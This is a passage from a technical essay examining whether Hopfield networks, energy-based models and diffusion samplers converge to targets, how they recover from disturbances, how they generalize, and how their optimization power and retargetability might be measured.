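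They attribute the deviation to a bias toward smoothness. A network that handles many inputs tends to blend the flows it learned for neighbouring inputs, and a blend of two correct denoising flows is generally not a correct denoising flow. The study did not disturb any runs, and it compares a model with its own outputs instead of with real data. But it shows that the exact recovery results can be unreliable for conditional models, especially mid-run, where the deviation mainly appears.

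### Samplers that infer the noise level

One remedy is to use an autonomous sampler, whose network takes the current state as input but not the noise level. A disturbance then cannot create a mismatch between the state and the noise level given to the network.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?*, removed this input from several existing designs and retrained them. The table shows some of their FID scores on CIFAR-10:

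| Model | Sampler | With noise level | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow Matching | deterministic, 100 steps | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| EDM, a widely used diffusion design | deterministic | 1.99 | 3.36 |
| uEDM, their modified version of EDM | deterministic | 2.04 | 2.23 |
| DDIM, which predicts the noise | deterministic, 100 steps | 3.99 | 40.90 |
| DDIM | stochastic, 100 steps | 8.07 | 10.85 |

Most designs lost some quality, Flow Matching improved slightly in this test, and only the deterministic version of DDIM failed badly. uEDM's score of 2.23 is close to the best in the table, so an autonomous sampler can produce good images.

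It works because a noisy image usually reveals how noisy it is. Sun and colleagues consider a single known image with d pixel values in the Flow Matching set-up. If the true noise level is σ, the uncertainty that remains after seeing the noisy image has variance

σ²/(2d)

This is the same relative error as in estimating a standard deviation from d independent measurements. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the typical error is about 1.3% of σ. A network is not given the clean image, but in a simulation with 15,000 animal photographs, the noise level was still nearly certain.

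Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues give a geometric reason. If the data lie on a surface with few dimensions in a space with many, most of the noise points away from the surface, so the state's distance from it indicates the noise level. A state very close to the surface must have low noise even when the space has few dimensions. They tested this by placing data from two concentric circles in spaces of 2 to 128 dimensions. In 2 dimensions, both autonomous models they trained, one using Flow Matching and one predicting the noise, produced blurred results. In 8 dimensions, the Flow Matching model produced clean circles, while the noise-predicting model left scattered points. In 128 dimensions, both worked.

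To explain the difference, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues split the error in the sampler's velocity into two factors:

velocity error = gain × error from not knowing the noise level

The gain is the number by which the sampler multiplies the network's output. It depends on what the network predicts:

- If the network predicts the noise, the gain grows as 1/b as the noise b approaches zero. It amplifies small misjudgements of the noise level, and the velocity error grows without limit.
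- If the network predicts the clean image, the gain grows even faster, as 1/b². But near separate data points the network's error vanishes exponentially, so the product still goes to zero.
- If the network predicts the velocity, as in Flow Matching, the gain is 1 and amplifies nothing.

Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues conclude that noise prediction is structurally unstable in autonomous models. Sun and colleagues' table supports a narrower claim, because the noise-predicting DDIM fails with the deterministic sampler but works with the stochastic one. Sun and colleagues suggest that independent noise at each step lets errors cancel, whereas errors in a deterministic run tend to add up in the same direction.

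### Fields that stop at the data and fields that cross it

A sampler can still depend on time after the noise level is removed from the network's input, because it may take its step sizes from a schedule. Suppose a disturbance raises the noise in a Flow Matching state from 0.5 to 0.6. An autonomous network may detect the extra noise and output the right velocity, but the remaining scheduled steps still add up to only 0.5, so the run ends with a noise level of 0.1.

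Extra steps at the end do not solve the problem in general, because the velocity is not always zero at clean data. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues distinguish attractor fields, which vanish at clean data, from transport fields, which have a finite, nonzero velocity there. In Flow Matching, the velocity at a clean image y is about −y. The sampler moves against this velocity, so an extra step of 0.1 would multiply the image by about 1.1 and increase its contrast by about 10%.

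Equilibrium Matching, which Runqian Wang and Yilun Du introduced in 2025, trains an attractor field. Its network learns the velocity multiplied by a function c(σ) that falls to zero at the data. In the simplest case, c(σ) = σ, and each step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining noise. With a step size of 0.1, 40 steps reduce a state at noise level 0.5 to 0.007 and a state disturbed to 0.6 to 0.009. One or two extra steps make up the difference, as in Flint's square-root program.

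An autonomous field also has something like the fixed landscape of a Hopfield network. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues define a single energy for each state, the negative logarithm of its probability averaged over all noise levels. At the data, this energy falls to minus infinity and its slope also becomes infinite. They show that the learned field multiplies the slope by a factor that shrinks as fast as the slope grows, which keeps the motion finite. But if the noise level can't be clearly inferred from the state, the field contains an extra term and does not simply follow this energy.

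*Equilibrium Forcing* shows that the same trained weights can produce either an attractor or a transport field, depending on how the sampler is run. Its network learns the ordinary Flow Matching velocity without the noise level as an input. A small additional network estimates the noise level from the main network's activations, and the sampler uses this estimate to set its step size. If the step size falls to zero along with the noise, the data acts as an attractor for the sampler.

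The Minecraft results separate the effects of these changes. Ordinary Flow Matching had an FVD of about 104. Removing the noise level from the network's input lowered it to 79, accelerated steps lowered it to 68, and setting the step size from the noise reading lowered it to 64. The last change, which closes the loop, had the smallest effect, and all but the first figure come from a single random seed. Acceleration helped with attractor fields, but with one type of transport field the accelerated closed-loop sampler did much worse, with an FVD of 204. According to the paper, momentum carries the sample past the data when the field does not vanish there.

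Feedback can also help a sampler finish in a fixed number of steps. In another version, each step equals the estimated remaining noise divided by the number of steps left. If a disturbance raises the noise from 0.5 to 0.6 with 50 steps to go, the next step grows from 0.010 to 0.012. With 50 steps in total, this method had an FVD of 91 on Minecraft, compared with 135 for Flow Matching. On robot videos, where the researchers adapted a much larger model, the scores were almost equal at 107 and 109.

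Another version, with no fixed deadline, continues until the estimated noise falls below a threshold, then takes eight more steps to remove the remaining noise.

*Equilibrium Forcing* comes closest to testing a deliberate disturbance in its replanning test, which gives the model new real frames while it still has unfinished predictions of future frames. Flow Matching needed 13% to 29% more computation than the paper's adaptive sampler to reach the same video quality.

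There is less evidence about whether attractor samplers reach the right distribution. *Equilibrium Forcing* reports that Equilibrium Matching beat Flow Matching on ImageNet (FID 15.7 versus 18.9). It also cites concurrent work that found that multiplying the training target by c(σ) can bias the final distribution. After training, a field that should vanish at the data may not vanish exactly, and long runs could then drift, as they do in many energy-based models.

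### Which samplers recover

If the target is one particular image, these samplers generally don't return to it after a disturbance. Even an ideal attractor field is zero everywhere on the surface of plausible images, so it can't undo a push along that surface. The exception is a sampler that has memorized separate training examples, which returns to the same example if the push leaves it in the same basin.

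If the target is the whole surface, a scheduled sampler still reaches it after a moderate push early in the run. The support for this is stronger for the stochastic version, both in theory and in image editing. Neither version recovers from a late push off the surface. A disturbance that changes the amount of noise can cause problems even earlier, because the network's second input then indicates the wrong noise level.

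An autonomous sampler with scheduled steps avoids the wrong input but may still stop too early or too late. One that also sets its steps from the current state should recover from later pushes if it has steps left. An attractor sampler that runs until the noise is gone has the strongest claim to pass Flint's fourth test, which has no deadline as he wrote it. This is partly a prediction, because the experiments mostly involve the samplers' own errors.

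How well a sampler recovers also depends on the type of disturbance. Extra Gaussian noise resembles the noise used in training, so an autonomous sampler can detect and remove it. A clean patch pasted into a noisy picture is harder to handle, because no single noise level is right for both the patch and its surroundings. *Equilibrium Forcing* says that its noise estimates may be wrong for states unlike those in the training data.

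## What the trained dynamics converge to

People who train image generators usually want new pictures that resemble the training data, but a diffusion network that minimized its training loss perfectly would return only the training pictures.

### Why a perfect denoiser only copies

A perfect denoiser copies training images because of the collapse that Biroli and colleagues studied. As the noise level σ falls, the nearest training image increasingly dominates the denoiser's weighted average, and the sampler moves to that image. If the nearest training image is 1 unit away and the next nearest is 1.1 units away, the nearest has 1.1 times the weight of the other at σ = 1, about 36,000 times at σ = 0.1, and more than 10¹⁸ times at σ = 0.05.

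There is also an ideal denoiser for the whole population that the training set was drawn from, such as all photographs of faces. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, show that a network close to this population ideal must also generate images with nearly the right distribution:

KL(data, model) ≤ ∫ [MSE(network, σ) − MSE(ideal, σ)] σ⁻³ dσ

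KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and MSE is the mean squared denoising error over the whole population. Training uses only a sample, so it cannot minimize the MSE directly. A generator produces new images only if its network falls short of the optimal denoiser for the training set, and those images are good only if the network is close to the optimal denoiser for the population.

### From copies to new images

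Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, followed this change as the training set grew. They used four image datasets and trained diffusion models on 38 different amounts of data from each, from two images up to the full training set. Each model then generated four times as many images as it had trained on, and the researchers sorted the results into three groups:

- A memorized image nearly matches a training image.
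- A spurious image nearly matches another generated image but no training image.
- A generalized image matches neither.

Models trained on little data mostly produced memorized images. As the data grew, memorized images became much rarer, spurious images appeared for a while, and generalized images became the most common. For photographs of churches, spurious images were most common at 4,896 training images, according to Pham's 2026 thesis. For CIFAR-10, all three kinds were present at 7,310. The thesis also reports that larger networks need more data before they stop memorizing.

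An overloaded Hopfield network has unwanted minima, usually called "spurious". Pham and colleagues interpret such minima here as the first sign of generalization. One model, trained on shirts with two sleeves and shirts with none, repeatedly generated a shirt with one sleeve, which was not in the training data. The repetition suggests that the one-sleeved shirt has its own basin of attraction.

The researchers also estimated basin sizes by adding more and more noise to a finished image until the sampler could no longer restore it. Memorized images had the largest basins, followed by spurious ones, while those of generalized images had almost no volume. These differences support the classification, which is otherwise sensitive to the number of generated images. When the researchers generated eight times as many images as they had trained on, they found more spurious ones near the peak. Some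 images that appear only once may have basins too small for two runs to land in.

A two-dimensional example shows why generalized images have such small basins. If the data fill a circle of radius 1, the energy at low noise is approximately

E = (R − 1)²

where R is the distance from the centre. Every point on the circle is a minimum, so the dynamics correct a push towards or away from the centre but not a push around the circle. Networks trained on two points from the circle formed a basin around each. With nine points, some attractors lay away from the data, and with 1,000 the samples spread along the whole circle.

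The theory behind this interpretation explains less than the experiments do. Pham and colleagues point out that two stored patterns can share a single minimum in the energy of an ideal model, but this happens only while the noise is high compared with the distance between the patterns. In the earlier example with +1 and −1, the shared minimum splits once σ falls below 1, and an ideal sampler finishes at one of the two numbers. The spurious images that remain at the end of a run must therefore come largely from the network's inaccuracy. Pham and colleagues treat it as an empirical finding that a prediction about ideal networks carries over to real ones.

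The evidence for Stable Diffusion is weaker. It comes from measuring how sharply the energy curves around a few hand-picked images. Curvature was highest around a copy of a training image and intermediate around pictures of a room with a changed rug or curtains. The model returned to similar pictures of the room from different starting noise. This is consistent with spurious attractors in large models but does not show how common they are.

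### Two networks that produce the same face

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested whether the final images depend on the particular training set. They removed near-duplicates from a collection of celebrity photographs, shrunk to 80 × 80 pixels, and split the rest into two non-overlapping sets. They trained one network on each set and started both samplers from the same noise.

With 1 to 100 images per set, each network reproduced its own training images. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled the closest images in either training set. The result also held for 20,000 bedroom photographs per set, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

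This agreement is stronger evidence of generalization than new-looking images alone, because a network could produce novel images that depend on accidents of its training data. In one example, though, the two networks began from the same noise but diverged about halfway through and produced different faces. Agreement also does not prove that the networks have learned the true distribution, since two networks of the same design can share errors.

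Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the agreement to a bias built into the networks. Their denoisers break an image into wave-like patterns that follow its outlines and smooth regions, and suppress the patterns that are weak compared with the noise. This works well for photographs, but the networks do it even when it is a poor choice. In a dataset of disks that varied in only five ways, an ideal denoiser would preserve five directions of variation at low noise. The trained network also preserved several extra wave patterns, and the noise left in them made its results worse.

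In another test, the pixels of every face were rearranged in the same random order. An ideal denoiser would do as well on these faces as on the originals, because it could reverse the rearrangement first, but the real network did much worse. What a sampler converges to therefore depends on the network's architecture as well as the data.

In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues propose a related mechanism: networks denoise each part of an image mainly from its surroundings. They combined ideal denoisers for small patches into a denoiser for whole images, which approximated how trained networks generalize. Such a denoiser can produce a new image even if it copies every patch from the training images. If an image had 16 patches and each could come from any of 100 training images, there would be 10³² combinations, though few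 of them would look coherent. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a network on 100 bedroom photographs, it produced patchworks of those photographs, a crude version of this effect.

### Hopfield networks with attractors at unseen examples

Hopfield networks can also form attractors at patterns that nobody stored, if the stored patterns have something in common. *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model* (2023) studies stored examples built from the same set of hidden patterns, called features. When the number of examples goes far enough beyond the network's storage capacity, the features become attractors.

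The Hebbian rule makes this plausible. Suppose each example is a sum of D features with random Gaussian coefficients, reduced to a + or − at each unit. Averaged over many examples, the product of the values at units i and j is approximately

(2/πD) Σₖ fₖᵢfₖⱼ

where fₖᵢ is the value of feature k at unit i. Apart from a constant, this is the weight the network would have if someone had stored the features directly. The accidental details of individual examples average out.

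Kalaj, Malatesta, Negri and colleagues (2024), in *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, found that storing still more examples produces attractors at new examples built from the same features. They explain these attractors as mixtures of the learned features, like the mixture states that interfere with recall in an ordinary Hopfield network. The same mechanism also produces attractors at the stored examples. Ten features allow 960 mixtures of three, counting each feature and its mirror image as separate choices.

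In Cowsik and Sriram's family-tree model, the amount of data can determine how general the attractors are. Each stored pattern is a noisy copy of a more general, unstored prototype further up the tree. Adding examples reinforces the features they share but interferes with the features that distinguish them. In one calculation with a cubic energy function and a tree seven levels deep, only the stored patterns were reliably stable with 6 branches at each prototype. With 15 branches, every level was stable, and with 60, only the prototype at the root was.

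Cowsik and Sriram stored black-and-white versions of clothing photographs and started the network from an ankle boot. Depending on the steepness of the energy function and the number of stored images, it settled on the original boot, a generic boot, a generic shoe, or a blank image. Near the boundary between two of these outcomes, it settled on a shoe with the raised front of a boot. The starting image was the same each time, so it alone does not determine where the network settles.

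### Basins around unseen texts

In *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*, Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026) looked for similar attractors in models that generate text. The forward process replaces some of a text's tokens (words or parts of words) with random ones. A transformer learns to estimate the probability of each possible token at every position in the original text, and the sampler uses these estimates to repair the text over many steps.

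The researchers trained 162 models in three sizes on between 0.01% and 100% of a standard text collection. To measure token recovery, they took 5,000 sequences from each model's training data and 5,000 unseen ones, each 128 tokens long. They corrupted some of the tokens, ran the sampler, and calculated

recovery rate = corrupted tokens restored to the original / all corrupted tokens

A second version removed the sampler's randomness by always choosing the most probable token. It also counted uncorrupted tokens, to test whether the model left correct text unchanged.

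Models trained on very little data restored their training texts perfectly but failed on unseen ones. In one example, a model trained on 0.07% of the data changed every token of a lightly corrupted unseen text, including the correct ones. As the training set grew, recovery of training texts fell and recovery of unseen texts rose, until the two rates matched. The researchers interpret this as basins shrinking around training texts and growing around unseen ones. Larger models needed more data to reach this point.

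The researchers also measured the entropy of the network's predictions, which is near zero when the network assigns almost all the probability to one token. With very little training data, entropy was near zero for both training texts and texts generated from noise, as expected if the network copies its training data. The two entropy distributions differed at intermediate amounts of data and matched again, at higher entropy, with the full dataset. Even then, some tokens still had very low entropy. The researchers suggest these may be function words or parts of common phrases, which have to stay fixed for a sentence to remain fluent.

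Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery results do not prove that unseen texts have basins. A model that predicts missing words well would restore many tokens even if the text were not an attractor. As evidence for basins, they note that the sampler returns close to the original text rather than to an unrelated one. When it fails to restore a token, the replacement usually fits the grammar and meaning of the sentence, so the sampler may have moved to another wording within the same basin.

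The target is a set of acceptable wordings. Without randomness, the sampler leaves an unseen text unchanged if it is uncorrupted, but average recovery is below 100% after any corruption. The dynamics do not reliably return to the exact text, just as an image sampler does not undo a change that turns one plausible image into another. Recovery measures only what happens near a chosen text, not how often the sampler reaches that text from noise.

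### Attractors without an energy function

The text models do not need an energy function to form these attractors. Pham and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simpler network of ±1 units whose weights need not be symmetric. Training makes each unit's correct value as probable as possible given all the other units. For each training example x, it changes the weight from unit m to unit l in proportion to

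xₗxₘ[1 − tanh(Mₗ)]

The first part is the Hebbian rule. Mₗ is the margin, which is positive when the other units push unit l towards its correct value and grows as they push harder. The factor in brackets falls from 1 at a margin of 0 to 0.24 at a margin of 1 and 0.005 at a margin of 3. Training therefore concentrates on units that are wrong or only just right, whereas Hopfield's one-shot rule treats every unit alike.

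Large margins create basins because a unit can keep its correct value even when some of its inputs are wrong. If κ is the smallest margin, measured in standard deviations of a typical input signal, flipping a share ρ of the inputs adds noise of about 2√ρ. The pattern should survive if κ is larger than this, so

ρ < κ²/4

The best possible weights give a margin of κ = 1 at a load of about 0.52 random patterns per unit and κ = 0.5 at about 0.96. The bound then allows a quarter of the units to be wrong at the lower load and about 6% at the higher one. In simulations with 250 units, the measured basins were larger than the bound calculated from the margins that training achieved.

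This argument guarantees less than Hopfield's energy proof because it shows only that states near a training example return to it. A run that starts far from every example could still cycle forever. Its application to transformers is also partly an analogy. The researchers note that only one term of the text models' training loss corresponds directly to the simple network's loss, and they leave the effect of the other terms to future work. Still, the simple network shows that a system can pass Flint's tests near its stored patterns even if no quantity decreases with every update.

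### The most probable images are not the ones samplers produce

Because the score points towards more probable states, one might expect a diffusion sampler to end at the most probable images. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, found that it does not. They ran the ordinary stochastic sampler down to a chosen noise level, then kept its pull towards higher probability but stopped adding noise:

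x_new = x + δ∇log p_σ(x)

For data that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, this shifts samples towards the peak. The final samples have a standard deviation of 0.71 if the noise stops at σ = 1, and 0.1 if it stops at σ = 10. In this case, the rule finds the most probable clean image given the noisy one, but for real images it is an approximation.

The approximation found images that ordinary sampling misses. On CIFAR-10, Karczewski and colleagues compared its results with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and none of the ordinary samples had a higher likelihood. In models of faces, churches and everyday objects, the high-likelihood images were blurry if the noise stopped late in the run. If it stopped earlier, they looked like cartoons, although the training data contained none. If it stopped earlier still, they were nearly blank.

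Blurring real photographs had the same effect. Across 192 face photographs at each of seven levels of blur, the estimated likelihood rose with the amount of blur. Images that contained less information, as measured by compressed file size, also had higher estimated likelihoods, with a correlation of 97%.

This is because an image can have a high probability density even though images like it are rare. In the earlier 3,072-value example, the all-zero image has about e¹⁵³⁶ times the density of a typical sample, but far more images lie about 55 units from it than near it. Samplers reach the region that contains most of the total probability, which counts against the idea that they maximize density.

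### Outputs that nobody intended

Reaching the cartoons required changing the sampler's rule, so they are not attractors of the ordinary sampler. The unmodified sampler does, however, return to the one-sleeved shirt from many starting states. This is a failure if the target set contains only real kinds of shirt, but robust convergence if it includes the one-sleeved shirt.

Outputs can also fall between two intended targets without being attractors. A deterministic sampler that takes a finite number of steps with a continuous network is a continuous function from noise to images. If one starting noise produces a shoe and another produces a boot, gradually changing the first noise into the second changes the image continuously from shoe to boot. When shoes and boots form separate groups, some intermediate images belong to neither. A more accurate network can make the starting noises that lead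 to these images rarer but cannot eliminate them. In the two-number example, 0.8% of runs with the ideal denoiser are still between −0.76 and 0.76 when σ reaches 0.1, and the share shrinks towards zero as σ falls further.

Unintended outputs can also have low energy. In the CIFAR-10 models, Pham and colleagues found that spurious images had lower average energy than memorized or generalized ones during the transition from copying training images to generating new ones. Energy therefore cannot be used to tell the outputs the designer wanted from the rest.

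### Specifying the target in advance

Flint's definition would be trivial if people could choose the target set after seeing where a system ends up, because every system ends up somewhere. The designer of an associative memory below its capacity, or of a diffusion model trained on a few images, can avoid this problem by listing the training examples beforehand and checking whether disturbed runs return to them.

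A model that generalizes has no such list, but held-out data can serve a similar purpose. The language researchers used test texts that the models had never seen, so they did not derive the target from the models' behaviour. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' experiment allows a more precise prediction. Someone could record the face that the first network produces from a given noise image and predict that the second network will produce nearly the same face from the same noise. The prediction would usually be right, but it requires having already observed a network of the same design.

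A general rule for the target is harder to write down. "Every image at least as probable as a typical photograph" would include blurred and cartoon-like images. A better rule would describe the region where held-out images typically lie, and people would have to decide how far from those images an output could be and still count.

Nobody could have predicted the one-sleeved shirt from the designer's goals. But an observer could find it in one set of runs, add it to the target set, and test whether new runs return to it after being disturbed. This test isn't trivial, because the new runs might not return. If they did, that would show that the shirt is an attractor, but not that the designer wanted it.

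## Measuring how strongly and how flexibly these systems converge

Flint calls the ball in the valley a weak case of optimization. Whether a memory network or an image sampler is also a weak case depends on the measure. One approach measures how small a target the system reaches, while Flint's three dimensions describe how the system responds to changes.

### Optimization power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, proposed the count in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires an ordering of all possible states from best to worst:

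optimization power = −log₂(states at least as good as the one reached / all states)

Each halving of the share adds one bit, so a one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits.

The eight-unit Hopfield network, with its two groups of four units, has 256 states. If lower energy counts as better, its four minima tie for best, and a run that reaches any of them scores −log₂(4/256) = 6 bits. If only pattern A counts as success, reaching it scores 8 bits.

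The score depends only on the final state, not on how the network reached it. A state with one wrong unit has an energy of −1.5, and 36 of the 256 states have an energy that low or lower. That state therefore scores 2.8 bits before the network runs, and correcting the error adds only 3.2 bits.

Larger networks score far higher. For example, a network of 1,000 units can store 32 patterns and recall them exactly. With their mirror images, these patterns give 64 good states out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so reaching one scores 994 bits.

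A high score shows that many variables reached their target values, but not that those values were hard to find. A program that sets 1,000 bits of memory to zero scores 1,000 bits. A diffusion sampler that shrinks a region tenfold in each of 3,072 directions scores about 10,200 bits, and so does a program that divides every pixel value by ten.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader objected that his measure depends mostly on the size of the problem space and ignores the number of trials. Another pointed out that climbing a single hill can score as high as finding the highest of many peaks. Someone replied that this was a separate question about effort. The difference between finding a local optimum and a global one matters for Hopfield networks, because they only move downhill in energy and stop at the first minimum they reach, even if a much lower one exists elsewhere.

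Yudkowsky also says that it is useful to talk about optimization when an observer can predict a narrow outcome but not the detailed steps leading to it. The eight-unit network meets this condition in a small way. When it starts in any of the 16 states that differ from A by one unit in each group, the random update order determines which unit flips first, but the network always reaches A. Yudkowsky stresses that the condition depends on what the observer knows. It would not hold for someone who knew the update order and could therefore predict every flip.

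### Choosing a baseline, a resolution and a system

The count above treats all 256 states as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces this assumption with a default distribution, which describes what would happen without intervention. Optimization power is then −log₂ of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one reached.

One reasonable default is the distribution of starting states, because a Hopfield network with all its weights set to zero never changes state. Suppose each run starts from pattern A, with a 10% chance of flipping each unit. The eight-unit network then starts in one of its minima 43% of the time, so reaching one scores 1.2 bits instead of 6. At the same flip rate, the 1,000-unit network scores 152 bits instead of 994.

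One commenter on that post argued that finding the right default is basically the entire problem. *How to measure optimisation power* raises a related objection, questioning what "a million random tries" means in the usual explanation of a one-in-a-million result. The answer matters a great deal for an image sampler, because random pixel values almost never produce a face, while photographs picked at random often contain one.

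For continuous states, the bit count also needs a tolerance. A circle has zero area, so its share of a plane is zero and reaching it exactly would score infinitely many bits. For a circle of radius 1 inside a 4 × 4 square, ending within 0.1 of the circle scores 3.7 bits, and ending within 0.01 scores 7.0.

Each halving of the tolerance adds one bit for every direction in which the target has no width beyond the tolerance. If plausible images with 3,072 pixel values varied in only 100 directions, each halving would add 2,972 bits. The limited precision of stored pixel values caps the score, but the cap is arbitrary too. At 8 bits per value the maximum is 24,576 bits, and storing the same picture at 16 bits per value doubles it.

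Flint insists that the system is the whole physical computer, whose states are arrangements of its atoms, so the score also depends on which arrangements are counted. Among those in which a working computer runs the eight-unit network, the four minima may still have a share of about 1 in 64. Counting every possible arrangement of the same atoms makes the score extremely high, but almost entirely because so few arrangements form a computer, rather than because the network recalls a pattern.

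In physical terms, the eight-unit network also reaches a small target only if the observer's preference ordering ignores the heat its hardware releases. In Yudkowsky's example, forcing a switch from an unknown setting to a known one releases at least one bit of entropy elsewhere, perhaps as waste heat. Likewise, if the network starts in a random state, it removes 6 bits of entropy from its units, and its hardware has to release at least as much.

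Flint's second test requires only that the target set be small compared with the basin. Readers have complained that he never defines how small. One asked whether a target set with one state fewer than the whole space would qualify, and suggested measuring the ratio. In the eight-unit network, such a target would score 0.006 bits, and the bottle cap scores exactly 0. Bits therefore give the second test a scale but no natural threshold, and the result still depends on all the choices above.

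*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a different idea of optimizing power that does not count states. A "Boltzmann optimizer" shifts probability towards more valuable states, and its power k sets how sharply it does so:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(k × value)

If lower energy counts as higher value and the starting distribution is flat, a converged Langevin sampler has a power of k = 1/T. A model at temperature 1 therefore has a power of 1, regardless of how many pixels its images have. This measure is also partly arbitrary, because doubling the scale of the values halves k.

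### Robustness and duality

Flint's dimensions do not use these counts. All three kinds of system are robust to some changes to their state, though diffusion samplers correct such changes mainly early in a run.

However, most of the numbers in these systems are not part of the state. A network of 1,000 units has 499,500 separate weights. Hopfield networks also tolerate some damage to their weights, as Hopfield found when he replaced every weight with its sign. But changing a single bit of critical code can stop any of these programs, just as it can disable Flint's robot.

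The robot can also get the ball past a barrier, but these systems can't do anything comparable. If someone holds one unit of the eight-unit network at the wrong value, the other seven settle correctly, but the network's dynamics can't free the eighth.

Duality is high in all three because the weights act on the state and stay fixed while the state changes. The division between weights and state is clearest when a program applies a fixed network to an image. It is less clear in a physical circuit of neurons, where each neuron stores part of the state and helps change the rest.

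| | Hopfield network | Energy-based model | Diffusion sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the state it survives | Moderate damage to a pattern | Many, if the run continues and its long-run target is the intended one | Early pushes away from plausible images, few late ones |
| Changes to weights or code it survives | Some damage to weights, little to code | Little to code | Little to code |
| Duality | High in software, lower in a physical circuit | High | High |
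| Ways to retarget it | New weights, or an input that favours one stored pattern | Another energy function, or a different class label | A different prompt |

### Retargeting a memory

Retargetability varies much more. The ball in the valley has almost none, because a microscopic change generally cannot give it a new target. A tree is an intermediate case, since growing leaves of a different shape would require changing the genetic code in all its cells.

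A Hopfield network resembles the tree. Storing one more pattern in the 1,000-unit network changes every weight by 0.001, compared with a typical weight of about 0.006. The new target depends on all 499,500 of these small changes.

The storage rule is much easier to retarget than the finished network. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) formally defines a decision-maker as retargetable if rearranging the entries of its reward vector can reverse its preference between two sets of actions. In the Hebbian rule, the stored patterns play a role similar to that of the reward vector. Rearranging the entries of every pattern in the same way produces a network whose targets are rearranged to match and whose basins are the same size as before. If a program computes the weights from patterns stored in a file, editing the file is enough to change the targets.

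A biasing input can redirect the network without changing any weights. Adding a constant bᵢ to the field on each unit i adds −Σ bᵢsᵢ to the energy. In the eight-unit network, the weights can produce a field of at most 0.75, so a bias of 1 always determines a unit's value. Biasing two units in each half towards pattern B by this amount sends all 256 starting states to B, because the weights then determine the other four units. If the network had not stored the pattern, the input would generally have to specify much more of it to reach it.

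### Adding energy functions

Energy-based models can be combined by addition, since

exp(−E₁) × exp(−E₂) = exp(−(E₁ + E₂))

When two models' energies are added, a state is probable only if neither model gives it a high energy. For example, (x² − 1)² has valleys at −1 and +1, and adding (x − 1)² leaves a single valley at +1. A Langevin sampler can ignore the unknown normalizing constants Z and add the two gradients. Someone could therefore combine a model of faces with a model of smiling people without retraining either, although the sampler would still have to converge on the new landscape.

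Adding the scores of two diffusion models is less reliable, because multiplying two noised distributions does not give the same result as multiplying the clean distributions and then adding noise. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, credit Yilun Du and colleagues with first observing this. For example, the product of two identical bell curves with variance 1 has variance 0.5, and adding noise with σ = 1 raises it to 1.5. Adding the noise first gives each curve a variance of 2, and their product then has variance 1. The summed scores therefore pull too strongly towards the centre.

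### Prompts and guidance

A diffusion sampler that takes a text prompt is the easiest of these systems to retarget. Replacing "a red bird" with "a blue boat" changes a few bytes of memory and no weights. This is close to Flint's example of altering the robot's memory cells.

Switching the prompt works best before the run starts or soon after. Suppose the images for each prompt form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred in a different place for each prompt. By the recovery formula for disturbed samplers, a deterministic sampler that switches prompts at noise level σ = 10 still covers 90% of the distance to the new centre. If it switches at σ = 1 it covers 29%, and at σ = 0.1 only 0.5%. The robot could still change course late, because it could carry the ball back.

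Most text-to-image systems strengthen the effect of the prompt with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. An earlier method needed a separate image classifier to push samples towards the requested class. Ho and Salimans instead trained one network both with and without the class label, by replacing the label with an empty one in a random share of training examples. Shares of 10% and 20% worked about equally well, and 50% did worse. At each sampling step, the network runs twice and the sampler combines the results:

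guided score = γ∇log p(x|c) + (1 − γ)∇log p(x)

Here c is the prompt or label and γ is the guidance strength. (Ho and Salimans use w = γ − 1.) Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary sampling conditioned on c. Values above 1 push the image further towards features that distinguish images matching c from images in general.

The formula appears to target the distribution

p(x) × [p(x|c)/p(x)]^γ

A diffusion sampler with guidance strength γ is a Boltzmann optimizer with power γ. The value of an image x is log[p(x|c)/p(x)], which is high if the prompt c makes the image much more probable. Guidance strength would then be an adjustable level of optimizing power.

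*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) proves that neither of the two common types of sampler produces this distribution. Suppose, for example, that in some direction images matching the prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and images in general follow one with a standard deviation of 2, both with mean 0. At γ = 7.5, the target distribution has a standard deviation of 0.41, but the deterministic sampler, started from very high noise, produces samples with a standard deviation of 2^(−6.5), or about 0.01. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) identifies a term missing from the guidance formula that would push samples apart and preserve their variety.

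Ho and Salimans measured the trade-off on 128 × 128 ImageNet pictures, using 256 sampling steps. Inception score, where higher is better, rises when a classifier can identify the images confidently:

| Guidance strength γ | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2.0 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5.0 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improves both scores. Stronger guidance makes individual images easier to recognize, but as a group they resemble the real pictures less. Ho and Salimans saw less variety and more saturated colours in strongly guided samples. *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency* (Song and Lai, 2025) describes oversaturation and unrealistic artifacts as common results of high guidance.

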